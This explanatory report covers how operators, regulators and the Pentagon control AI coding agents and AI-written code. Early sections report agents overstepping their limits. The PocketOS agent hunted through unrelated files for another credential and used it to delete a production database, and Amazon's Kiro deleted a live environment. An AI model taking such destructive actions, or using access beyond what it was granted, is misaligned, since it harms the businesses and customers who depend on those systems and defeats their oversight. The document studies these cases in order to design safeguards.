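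Railway confirms the delete command, the token and the lack of any delay, but its account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) differs from Crane's on two points. Crane says every Railway token had unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. Abdelwahab also says Railway kept separate off-site copies for disasters, although the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

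The agent's reasons are much less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Futurism warns that Crane's account isn't wholly reliable, because it depends heavily on the agent's explanation of its own behaviour.

### Whether a person would have done the same

Amazon is right that a person with Kiro's role could have deleted the same environment, and anyone holding PocketOS's token could have sent the same command. People have also caused enormous damage without AI, for example through a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. But the harm from an excessive permission also depends on how often someone misuses it, and Amazon explains only why the permission existed.

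Critics have a better explanation for the misuse. A programmer with a login problem on a test system would rarely search unrelated files for another key and then use it to delete a storage volume. Abdelwahab argues that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift, and that it often fails to distinguish staging from production. Railway had an interest in drawing attention to the agent, but the sequence of events supports the argument. The difference between agent and programmer is smaller in the wiki case, since an engineer could have read the same outdated page and made the same mistake. The AI tool may have made the mistake more likely if its answer left out the page's age.

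Most technical controls would have worked equally well against a person, because a server can refuse a deletion no matter who requests it. An exception is a confirmation step that relies on hesitation, since having to type a volume's name may make a person stop and think, but an agent can just fill in the box. Crane therefore wants confirmation by a route the agent cannot complete, such as a text message.

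### An instruction in a prompt and a permission in the system

Crane calls the written rules given to an agent "advisory, not enforcing". An instruction such as "work only on staging" is text the model receives along with the task, the files and any error messages. It makes a forbidden action less likely, but no separate mechanism checks the model's next command against it. A server, by contrast, enforces a permission by checking what the agent's access token allows and rejecting anything else, whatever the model has read or concluded.

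An agent can break an instruction while trying to follow it. If the PocketOS agent thought the volume belonged only to staging, an instruction to "work only on staging" would not have stopped it. Its written rules also had gaps. The rule it quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but the agent deleted the volume through Railway's programming interface (API).

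Permissions can also be misconfigured, as Amazon's role was, but an engineer can test one in advance by trying a harmless deletion with the agent's token and checking whether the server refuses. Instructions are harder to test, because even a hundred successful trials would leave open a failure rate of about 3%. They are still useful for what permissions can't express, such as when to stop and ask, and developers can train models to avoid destructive actions.

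### Where each control would have acted

Least privilege would have stopped both deletions. AWS would have rejected Kiro's command if its role had not allowed it to delete the environment, and Railway would have rejected the deletion at PocketOS if the token had been limited to staging. But the narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes mostly limit where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's web addresses might still have been able to delete the live database, so Crane's demand for limits on each type of operation remains reasonable.

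It also helps to give an agent its own credentials. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, according to *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), a secondary account. If Kiro had had a separate identity, Amazon could have given it fewer permissions than the engineer, and Amazon's records would have shown which of them made each change. Separate credentials would not have been enough at PocketOS, where the agent found somebody else's token in a file. Running the agent where it could not read that file would have stopped it when it began searching.

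After the December outage, Amazon began requiring a second person's approval for production access. The same secondary account claims that a human engineer's change would normally have needed such approval even before the outage, but Kiro's did not. A reviewer who saw "delete and recreate" beside the name of a live service would have had a good chance of stopping the change. At PocketOS, a reviewer would have learned very little from a request showing only the volume's long identification code, so the request would also have had to state that the volume held live customer data. Approval offers less protection when reviewers stop checking what they approve. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Amazon engineer as saying that colleagues rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether".

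A delay before irreversible actions would have helped PocketOS most. Railway's website already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted data immediately. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have reduced the lost weekend to a short interruption. Railway has since added the delay (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). At Amazon, keeping the old environment for a day might have let engineers switch back to it instead of waiting for a rebuild. A delay doesn't protect against bad advice from a wiki unless following the advice means deleting something.

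Backups matter once every earlier control has failed. PocketOS needed a recent copy that its Railway token could not delete, preferably with a different provider. Railway's off-site copies survived, but PocketOS could not plan around them because it didn't know they existed or how long recovery would take. For a payment system or a hospital, three days of uncertainty could be a disaster even if all the data were recovered. Crane asks providers to publish recovery times, and an operator can also measure its own recovery time by practising a full restoration.

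Staged release means making a change in a small part of a system first and continuing only if that part keeps working. It is most relevant to the March 5 outage, which Amazon blamed on a code deployment. If the fault appeared as soon as the new code ran, a release to 1% of shoppers would have revealed it at checkout while the other 99% kept buying. In the wiki incident, staged release could have limited the harm after the engineer acted on the advice. The December failure stayed within one of AWS's 39 regions, which suggests that the separation between regions worked. PocketOS had one live database and no smaller part on which to try a deletion.

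### Later incidents and the missing failure rates

Similar accidents followed. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 wrongly treated a live database as a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. In October, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished edit of a television season (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells security products, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The count doesn't give a failure rate because it leaves out the tasks that agents completed safely.

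As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a coding agent causing an outage at a bank or a utility. This is weak evidence of safety, because companies seldom publish the causes of their failures.

AI played an indirect part in outages at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase in November. AI models had found large numbers of security flaws, and the banks were hurrying to install patches before attackers could exploit the flaws. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the bank outages and to one at the National Security Agency. Bank of America's chief executive gave a similar explanation, according to Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*. None of these accounts describes a coding agent writing or installing the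 banks' patches.

The November outages show how hard it is to keep careful controls under pressure. Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit a known flaw in the meantime. A bank therefore has to weigh the risk of a bad patch against the risk of a break-in, and a slower release isn't always safer.

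No operator seems to have published failure rates for its own AI-assisted changes. Amazon says its AI tools are no more prone to mistakes than people are, according to LeadDev, but to support that claim it would have to show how many AI-assisted and human changes it made to comparable systems, and how many of each caused an incident. The available figures come from companies that sell code-checking products. Nolan cites CodeRabbit's finding that AI-written code had about 1.7 times as many issues as human code in 470 open-source pull requests, but those are faults found in review, not failures in live operation. Nolan also cites the security firm Apiiro's finding that developers using AI introduced roughly ten times as many security issues as those who didn't, but that total would rise if they simply wrote more code.

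## Knight Capital's 2012 loss and the controls on automated trading

Even an operator that doesn't know how often its AI-assisted changes fail can limit the damage from one bad change. Stock markets have detailed rules for this, because trading software can lose large sums before anyone finds the fault. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million through a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes and did not involve AI. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

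### One server out of eight

Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders ("parent orders") and sent each to the market as one or more "child orders". In 2012 Knight's programmers wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. They meant the new code to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. They also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that controlled which function the router ran. Once the old code was gone, "yes" would start the new function instead.

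Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved the counting to an earlier point in the router's code, and nobody tested Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders if anything started it, even when the parent order was complete.

From July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

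The faulty server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

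Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit, fell behind when trading was heavy, and couldn't stop orders.

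Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Orders were still arriving with the flag set, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

### Why testing the new code would not have helped

The new code worked wherever Knight had installed it, and a test would have passed because the test machine would have had the new version. The failure came from a combination that existed only in the live system: old code on one server, a flag with a new meaning, and a counter that programmers had moved seven years earlier. A coding agent working from Knight's current source code would probably have missed it, because Power Peg would have looked deleted. To find the problem, someone had to check which code each server was running.

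Knight's staged release didn't help either. The stages took place before the exchange's programme began, so presumably no order with the flag reached the new code until August 1, when the function went into use on every server at once. Rollback failed because the technicians restored the old program while orders were still arriving with the flag set, and the old program was safe only without the flag.

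The SEC named simple measures that could have prevented the loss, including a second check of the installation and a retest of Power Peg in 2005. It also criticised Knight for having no adequate check on orders as they left the router. Such a check could have stopped the orders even if nobody at Knight remembered that Power Peg existed.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The final positions totalled $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes. At close to that pace, a connected limit would have stopped the router within seconds. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, so a $2 million position would have cost it roughly $140,000.

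### What the American and European rules require

The SEC had adopted its Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011, a year before Knight's loss. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* applies the rule to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Automatic checks must block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would breach a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is out of range, or if it appears to be a duplicate. The broker must keep these checks under its direct and exclusive control and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

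Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying. The SEC found the certificate defective because having a process doesn't mean that the controls are adequate. In its first review, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

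The EU's equivalent, a technical standard known as RTS 6 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017), covers development as well as live trading. A firm must test an algorithm away from its live systems, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise its release. Before release, the firm must also set limits on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of exchanges it uses. For each material change to the software, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. The standard refers to "the person" who made the change, so a firm that uses a coding agent would apparently still have to name a human.

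RTS 6 requires firms to limit order sizes and the number of messages sent during trading, and to use price collars, which block orders priced outside a set range. A throttle must switch off a strategy after a set number of repeated executions and keep it off until a designated employee turns it back on. The trader and an independent risk team must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.

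RTS 6 also requires a kill function, which the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), describes as the ability to pull any or all outstanding orders immediately. Pulling orders can't reverse completed trades, and it does little good if a faulty program keeps sending new orders, so Knight would also have had to disconnect its router from the market. RTS 6 separately requires firms to plan how to shut down an algorithm.

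The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) checked ten trading firms against RTS 6. All ten had adequate checks on outgoing orders, but some tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions, and some had outdated or undocumented release procedures. Judging by this small sample, firms seem better at limiting losses than at keeping faulty code out of the market.

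### What regulators have said about AI

As of early December 2026, neither rule seems to have an amendment for AI-written code. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is non-binding, notes that RTS 6 doesn't specifically address AI. Its comments on AI mostly concern models that help decide what to trade, but its advice on software changes applies whoever writes the code. ESMA recommends considering a retest after any change to how an algorithm splits or routes orders, and warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. That could easily happen if an agent edits the code every day.

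In the United States, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, takes a similar approach in its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025). The report lists coding among member firms' uses of generative AI, states that FINRA's existing rules apply to any technology, and suggests that firms log prompts and outputs and record which model version they used. FINRA's next annual report, published in December 2026, suggests keeping AI agents out of trading and payment systems and giving someone clear authority to shut them down, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). Keeping agents out of trading systems doesn't address code that an agent wrote and a person then installed there. The checks on outgoing orders cover that code because they apply to every order, regardless of who wrote the program that sent it.

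### An AI-written change that repeats orders

Suppose a broker's router sometimes loses a reply from an exchange. The broker asks a coding agent to make the router resend an order if no reply arrives within 50 milliseconds. The agent's code gives each copy a new number and ignores late replies to earlier copies. In testing, a simulated exchange replies in 5 milliseconds. The code passes every test, including one in which a reply is deliberately lost and the router resends the order, gets an answer and continues.

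On a busy morning, the real exchange takes 80 milliseconds to reply. The router stops waiting before the reply arrives and sends the same child order again, 20 times a second. Suppose this affects 25 parent orders, each to buy $100,000 of a different stock in child orders of $5,000, and every copy results in a purchase. The router is then buying $2.5 million of shares a second, close to Knight's average. After one second, the customers have everything they ordered, and all further purchases are unwanted.

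The table shows what would happen if each control were the only one working. The settings are invented. The losses assume Knight's 7% loss rate, which is probably too high for the smaller positions because Knight's own trading moved prices.

| Control | Setting | Router stops after | Unwanted shares | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of child orders compared with the parent order | $100,000 per parent | 1 second | None | About zero |
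| Throttle on repeated executions | 100 repeats | 5 seconds | $10 million | $0.7 million |
| Limit on the firm's unwanted position | $20 million | 9 seconds | $20 million | $1.4 million |
| Alert, then manual shutdown | Alert at 8 seconds, 2 minutes to act | 128 seconds | $318 million | $22 million |
| None | – | 45 minutes | $6.7 billion | $470 million |

Several standard checks would not trip at first, because each child order is small and close to the market price, and 500 orders a second may be normal for a busy router. The best protection is to add up the child orders and compare the total with the parent order. ESMA expects firms to do this, partly to prevent "possible loops of the executing algorithm".

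That check has to count the orders sent, because in this example the router ignores the replies. It should also run in a separate program that the agent can't edit, so the agent can't repeat its mistake there. The FCA found that many firms run their checks on an internal server, so an order that fails a check can't leave the firm.

A position limit caps the loss at roughly the same amount however fast the router runs. With manual shutdown, the loss grows with the router's speed, because a router running twice as fast buys twice as much in the two minutes a person needs to act. People are still needed afterwards to cancel outstanding orders, keep the router disconnected and sell the unwanted shares, and they can look for the bug once trading has stopped. Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and tried to repair the router while it was still trading.

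Stopping trading also delays customers' genuine orders. If a firm sets its limits too low, it will interrupt trading on busy days and come under pressure to raise them. ESMA therefore separates hard blocks, which traders must not be able to override, from soft blocks, which warn a trader at a lower threshold and can be overridden.

### Errors that no limit catches

These controls limit losses from both human-written and AI-written code, but only when an error affects something the firm has chosen to measure. Knight had a control against extreme prices, for example, but it didn't apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the loss.

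Knight had also received an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to produce live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised the firm for trying to prevent only an exact repeat, without asking whether other systems could send bad orders for other reasons.

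Setting a limit on the firm's total position takes less foresight than writing a check for one particular fault. The limit can catch repeated orders, purchases that should have been sales, and trades based on old prices, as long as they add up to a large position. But some errors create no unusual position. Suppose an AI-written change makes the billing program charge customers one cent too much per share. Every order would be the right size and at a normal price, and the firm's trading records would match the exchange's, so the overcharging could continue for months unless someone had thought to compare customers' bills with their trades.

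## How bank supervisors treat AI-written code

A firm depends on its own procedures for checking software to catch errors like the one-cent overcharge. Bank supervisors, the public agencies that examine whether banks operate safely, inspect those procedures at banks. Supervisors in the United States, Canada and the European Union have taken different approaches to AI-written code.

### The American guidance and its third footnote

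In 2011, US supervisors issued guidance on "model risk", known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. A model here is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The risk is that a bank loses money by relying on a wrong estimate. Supervisors asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and to have each one validated by people who hadn't built it. For a default model, validators would question the assumptions, compare predicted defaults with actual ones, and keep monitoring the model as conditions changed. Supervisors also asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get the model changed.

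The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. Issued jointly with two other agencies, it keeps validation, effective challenge and model inventories, but presents them as sound or common practice. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

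Footnote 3 of the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank still has to work out suitable governance and controls for whatever the guidance doesn't cover.

The exclusion covers the coding agent itself and doesn't change how the guidance treats the code it writes. A payment ledger was never a model under the guidance, which leaves out software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A default model coded by an agent is still in scope because it is an ordinary statistical model, regardless of who wrote the code. Even SR 11-7 was a poor fit for coding agents, since they produce programs rather than estimates.

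Banks lose a common procedure for examining the agent. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group, had instead argued that the principles of the older guidance should apply to AI, and complained that supervisors interpreted them inconsistently. A bank can still use the older guidance's method, for example by having people outside the development team try the agent on the bank's own code, record where it fails, and repeat the trial when the vendor updates the model.

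The agencies also promised to seek public comments on banks' use of AI through a request for information. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said the request would come "in the near future". It was still only planned on July 9, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and there seems to be no public sign of it as of early December.

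Examiners' questions about AI became part of routine bank examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October three top US regulators were asking whether banks use Chinese-developed technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own list of questions and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

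In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", its new name for AI. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC suggests grading a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank gives it, and how closely people oversee it. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Coding agents complicate this because the programs they draft keep running long after the agents have finished. An examiner who looked only at an agent's permissions could underrate the risk of one that drafts code for the payment ledger. The framework creates no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

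A bank that rents a coding model also has to manage an outside supplier. Under guidance that the federal agencies proposed in September, banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Writing code may not count as such an activity, but the bank runs the finished program itself and would be responsible for it either way. This guidance would also be non-binding, and the agencies are taking comments until December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

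### What Canada's supervisor suggests

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) warns in its July 2026 bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, that generative AI can reproduce unsafe patterns from its training data in the code it writes, and that an agent can put defective code into live operation by itself.

Its main suggestion for code is to check for vulnerabilities and breaches of secure-coding rules before release. This addresses a real weakness, since most of the programs in the experiment by Wu and colleagues worked but could not withstand attack. The check would not catch the one-cent billing error, which isn't a security flaw. To catch such errors, a Canadian bank depends on its ordinary controls on software development and releases, which OSFI covers in an existing guideline, B-13.

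OSFI also suggests requiring approval before an agent takes a high-risk action, and treating models, data, tools and agents as controlled technology assets. A bank that treated a coding agent as a controlled asset would record the model version and standing instructions its developers use, and would test and approve any change to either. Otherwise, a vendor's update could change the code that developers get from the same request without anyone at the bank noticing.

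Each agent would have its own identity, least-privilege access, and credentials that expire quickly. OSFI warns that shared or inherited credentials undermine accountability, which fits the account of Kiro using an engineer's permissions at Amazon. Short-lived credentials might have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent that found the token could not have used it after it expired. OSFI adds lists of permitted tools, logs of agents' actions, and periodic reviews of whether each agent still needs its access.

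The bulletin says institutions "can consider" these practices and doesn't make them compulsory. But OSFI ties them to guidelines it already uses in supervision: B-13 on technology and cyber risk, B-10 on suppliers, and E-21 on operational resilience. A bank that rejects short-lived credentials would probably have to show an examiner some other way of controlling access. For AI models, the bulletin also refers banks to E-23, Canada's guideline on model risk, whereas the US agencies took generative AI out of their model risk guidance.

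### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has set binding rules for information and communications technology (ICT) at banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 17, 2025. The same duties apply whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

Under DORA, a bank must record, test, assess, approve and verify every change to its ICT systems. A more detailed technical standard requires those who approve a change to be independent of those who request and implement it. The bank must also have a procedure for abandoning or reversing a change that goes wrong. A coding agent that wrote, approved and installed its own change would break the independence requirement even if the code had no faults.

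Banks must have independent testers test the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year. The technical standard also requires source-code reviews during development. Firms that supervisors select, generally the more important ones, must undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. If an agent changes a program every night, annual tests will miss most versions, so the check on each change has to provide most of the protection.

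A bank must notify its supervisor of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must send an intermediate report within 72 hours of that notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. The final report must explain the root cause, which is difficult if the bank can't establish which of many AI-written changes was running at the time. Firms in Germany have filed notably more reports under DORA than under the previous rules for payment firms, partly because more firms must report, according to Mondaq's *BaFin publishes its 2026 risks in focus*.

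A coding model that a bank rents almost certainly counts as an ICT service under DORA, because the definition covers digital services provided on an ongoing basis. The bank must enter the contract in a register and remains fully responsible for complying with the law. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the bank must have a tested plan for leaving. It is debatable whether a coding service supports such a function. Payments continue if the service goes down, but if the bank relies on it to repair the payment system, a long outage could turn a small fault into a serious one.

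Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, has published guidance on applying DORA to AI, the *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025). The guidance is non-binding, according to PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector*. BaFin asks for particular attention to AI-assisted code generation because it may introduce hidden dependencies or vulnerabilities, according to Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026). BaFin also wants the same development standards to apply outside the central IT department, which would cover a trader who builds a pricing tool with a coding agent.

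### Whether the ordinary rules are enough

The case for relying on existing rules is that faulty code costs customers the same amount whoever wrote it. Separate rules for AI-written code would also require banks to decide which code they cover, which is hard when a programmer has rewritten half of an agent's draft. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies that excluded agentic AI from their guidance.

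One argument for doing more is the volume of code. Suppose ten reviewers each spend five hours a day reviewing a total of 100 changes, or 30 minutes per change. If coding agents triple the number of changes, each gets ten minutes. The bank still records an independent person's approval of every change, so it appears to comply as well as before, though the reviewers have probably missed more errors.

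The most direct supervisory evidence in this dispute comes from Australia, where the prudential regulator, APRA (2026), examined selected large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025. It found that "the volume and speed of AI assisted software development" was causing strain, according to The Nightly's *Banks warned by Australian Prudential Regulation Authority to lift their game*. Internal auditors and risk staff often lacked the skills and tools to assess AI-assisted code generation, according to IDM's *APRA Threatens Action Over AI Governance Failures*. Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA calls for a step change in AI-related risk management and governance* (2026) reports that APRA now expects robust security testing of AI-generated code.

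APRA chose the firms, so its findings may not describe the whole industry. DX reported that pull requests had doubled in size, which is consistent with APRA's findings, but DX sells tools for measuring developers' work. Neither source shows that AI-written code has caused more failures at banks.

Supervisors could deal with the volume of AI-written code under existing rules. An examiner can ask how many changes each reviewer approved last month and how long the reviews took, and a bank can limit its agents to the number of changes its reviewers can read properly. It is harder to deal with the risk that many banks may depend on the same model, because rules that apply to one bank at a time can miss it.

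### Many banks and few models

Suppose 20 banks each have a 5% chance of installing a particular serious flaw this year. On average, one bank will have it. If the banks' mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more have the flaw is about one in 88 million. If all 20 use the same coding model, and that model makes the mistake either everywhere or nowhere, there is a 5% chance that every bank has it. Each bank's risk is 5% in both cases, so an examiner who visits one bank can't tell which case applies.

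Mistakes at banks that share a supplier are likely to be only partly correlated, because banks give their agents different tasks and code, and some will catch the flaw in review. But the failures shared by all six models in Wu and colleagues' experiment suggest that using different suppliers doesn't make mistakes independent either. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common suppliers accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that firms named. That survey covered all kinds of AI and is now two years old, so it is only a rough guide to coding agents.

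A bank may not know how far it depends on one model. APRA found that the underlying models and other suppliers are hard to see when AI is built into developer tools, according to IDM. Two coding tools from different vendors can run on the same model, so a bank that lists two suppliers may still depend on one model. DORA lets EU authorities directly oversee suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial system. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

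OSFI suggests that banks map their AI dependencies to critical operations, assess how easily they could replace each service, and report serious concentrations to the board. It also suggests that they test how they would handle AI outages and have manual fallbacks. APRA found few firms with tested plans for leaving or replacing a critical AI provider. It also found that contracts often lacked audit rights or a requirement to notify firms of model updates.

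The manual fallback for a coding agent is a team of programmers who can repair the bank's software without it. A bank could test this by planting a fault in a copy of its payment system, switching off the coding service, and timing the repair. If the programmers have approved the agent's code for two years without having to change it, the repair may take much longer than the bank expects.

Replacing the model is easier if the bank keeps its specifications, tests and build instructions outside the vendor's product. It can then ask a second model to redo some past changes and see whether the results pass the same checks. Changing suppliers lets the bank keep working through an outage or after a cancelled contract, but it leaves the first model's code in place. If that model turns out to have repeated a flaw, the bank needs to know which programs the model wrote, and with which version, so that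 it can find and repair them. Other banks may be doing the same repairs at the same time.

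## The Pentagon's 2026 rules for AI in software development

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, now requires its software teams to record which AI models they use. If a model repeats a flaw, the record helps them find the affected programs. The requirement is part of Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on September 8, 2026. The instruction is binding, unlike the American and Canadian guidance for banks. It applies across the department, including the military services, and any part that wants to deviate from it must request an exception.

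Most of the instruction is about speed. It tells teams to release software often, automate their testing and use AI. Paragraph 3.5 sets out the evidence that software needs, whoever wrote it, and paragraph 3.6 adds rules for AI.

### From prototype to operational use

The instruction exempts software funded through four of the department's research budgets, which run from basic research to prototypes. The exemption ends when the software moves into operational use or into acquisition, the process by which the department buys and fields equipment. A team can therefore demonstrate an AI-written prototype to generals without any of the required evidence, but needs that evidence once troops start to use the program.

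This makes the distinction between a demonstration and a deployment binding. But the exemption depends on the budget and the use, not on the danger, so a prototype that flies a real aircraft over a test range could be exempt and still hurt someone. The department's other safety rules would presumably apply.

A successful prototype also has to meet record-keeping rules that did not apply when the team wrote it. The team can list the components and run the tests later, but it can't work out which model wrote which function unless someone recorded it at the time. A team that hopes to see its prototype in service should keep those records from the first day.

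### What paragraph 3.6 requires

The instruction classes AI-generated code as "unverified input" and holds developers "fully accountable" for its security, functionality and integrity. In practice, a team can't cite the model's reputation, or its report that all tests passed, as proof that the code works. The code, including any automated tests the AI wrote, must go through "the same or similar" review and security testing as manually written code. Reviewers must look explicitly for security flaws, safety problems, logical errors and "subtle bugs" before the code is added to the project.

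A human must review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. For other changes, each part of the department decides how much review the risk justifies. The instruction doesn't define "security- or safety-critical". It also doesn't require the approver to be someone other than the developer who asked for the change, whereas EU banks must keep those roles separate.

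Teams may use only AI services that have passed the department's cybersecurity approval. The vendor must promise by contract not to share government data and prompts, or use them to train models outside the department. The service must also let designated officials audit and monitor its use. Developers may enter non-public code only into approved services on the department's own information systems.

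The required record covers the models, versions and significant datasets that a team used to generate or test software. The instruction doesn't mention prompts or specify how detailed the record must be, so a single list for each project seems to be enough. That list would show which projects used a bad model, but not which of a project's thousands of functions the model generated.

Paragraph 3.6 also covers AI that runs inside a finished system. For each "AI-enabled capability", the department must set performance benchmarks, check that the system meets them before deployment, and keep monitoring its performance in operation. An ordinary program that an AI wrote doesn't obviously count as an AI-enabled capability, so its evidence comes mainly from review and testing.

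### One change and its evidence package

Suppose an Air Force team maintains the software that plans a surveillance drone's route home if the drone loses its radio link. The team asks a coding agent to make the planner reject any route that crosses closed airspace. The agent writes 60 lines of code and adds an open-source geometry library, which calculates whether a line crosses an area. The change affects a safety-critical function, so a human has to approve it.

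The evidence package includes a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the program's components. The list now contains the geometry library and its version. If someone discovers a flaw in the library in 2028, the department can search its SBOMs for every system that uses it. But if the agent had reproduced the library's faulty function from memory instead of adding the library, the flaw would be in the program without any entry in the SBOM.

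The package also needs provenance, a verifiable record of where the software came from and how the team built it. An automated build system turns the approved source code into a program and records the source version, the tools used and the time of the build. It then calculates a hash of the program file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Finally, it uses a secret key to produce an attestation, a signed statement that contains the hash and the build record.

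Before installing the program, the ground station recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If someone has tampered with the file, the hashes won't match and the installation stops. A routine comparison of hashes would also have shown Knight Capital that one of its eight servers was running an old program.

A valid signature shows that the program came from the approved source code, but not that the source code is correct. If the agent confused feet with metres when it compared the drone's height with the top of the closed area, the build system will still sign the faulty program.

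Test results are better evidence of whether the code is right. The team can try routes that cross the closed area, touch its corner or pass just above it. The department also expects static analysis, which examines code without running it, and fuzz testing, which feeds a program many random or malformed inputs. Government testers evaluate the software in realistic missions and periodically attack it. The instruction extends this adversarial testing to the code repository and the build system, because an attacker who controls the build system could produce a malicious program with a valid signature.

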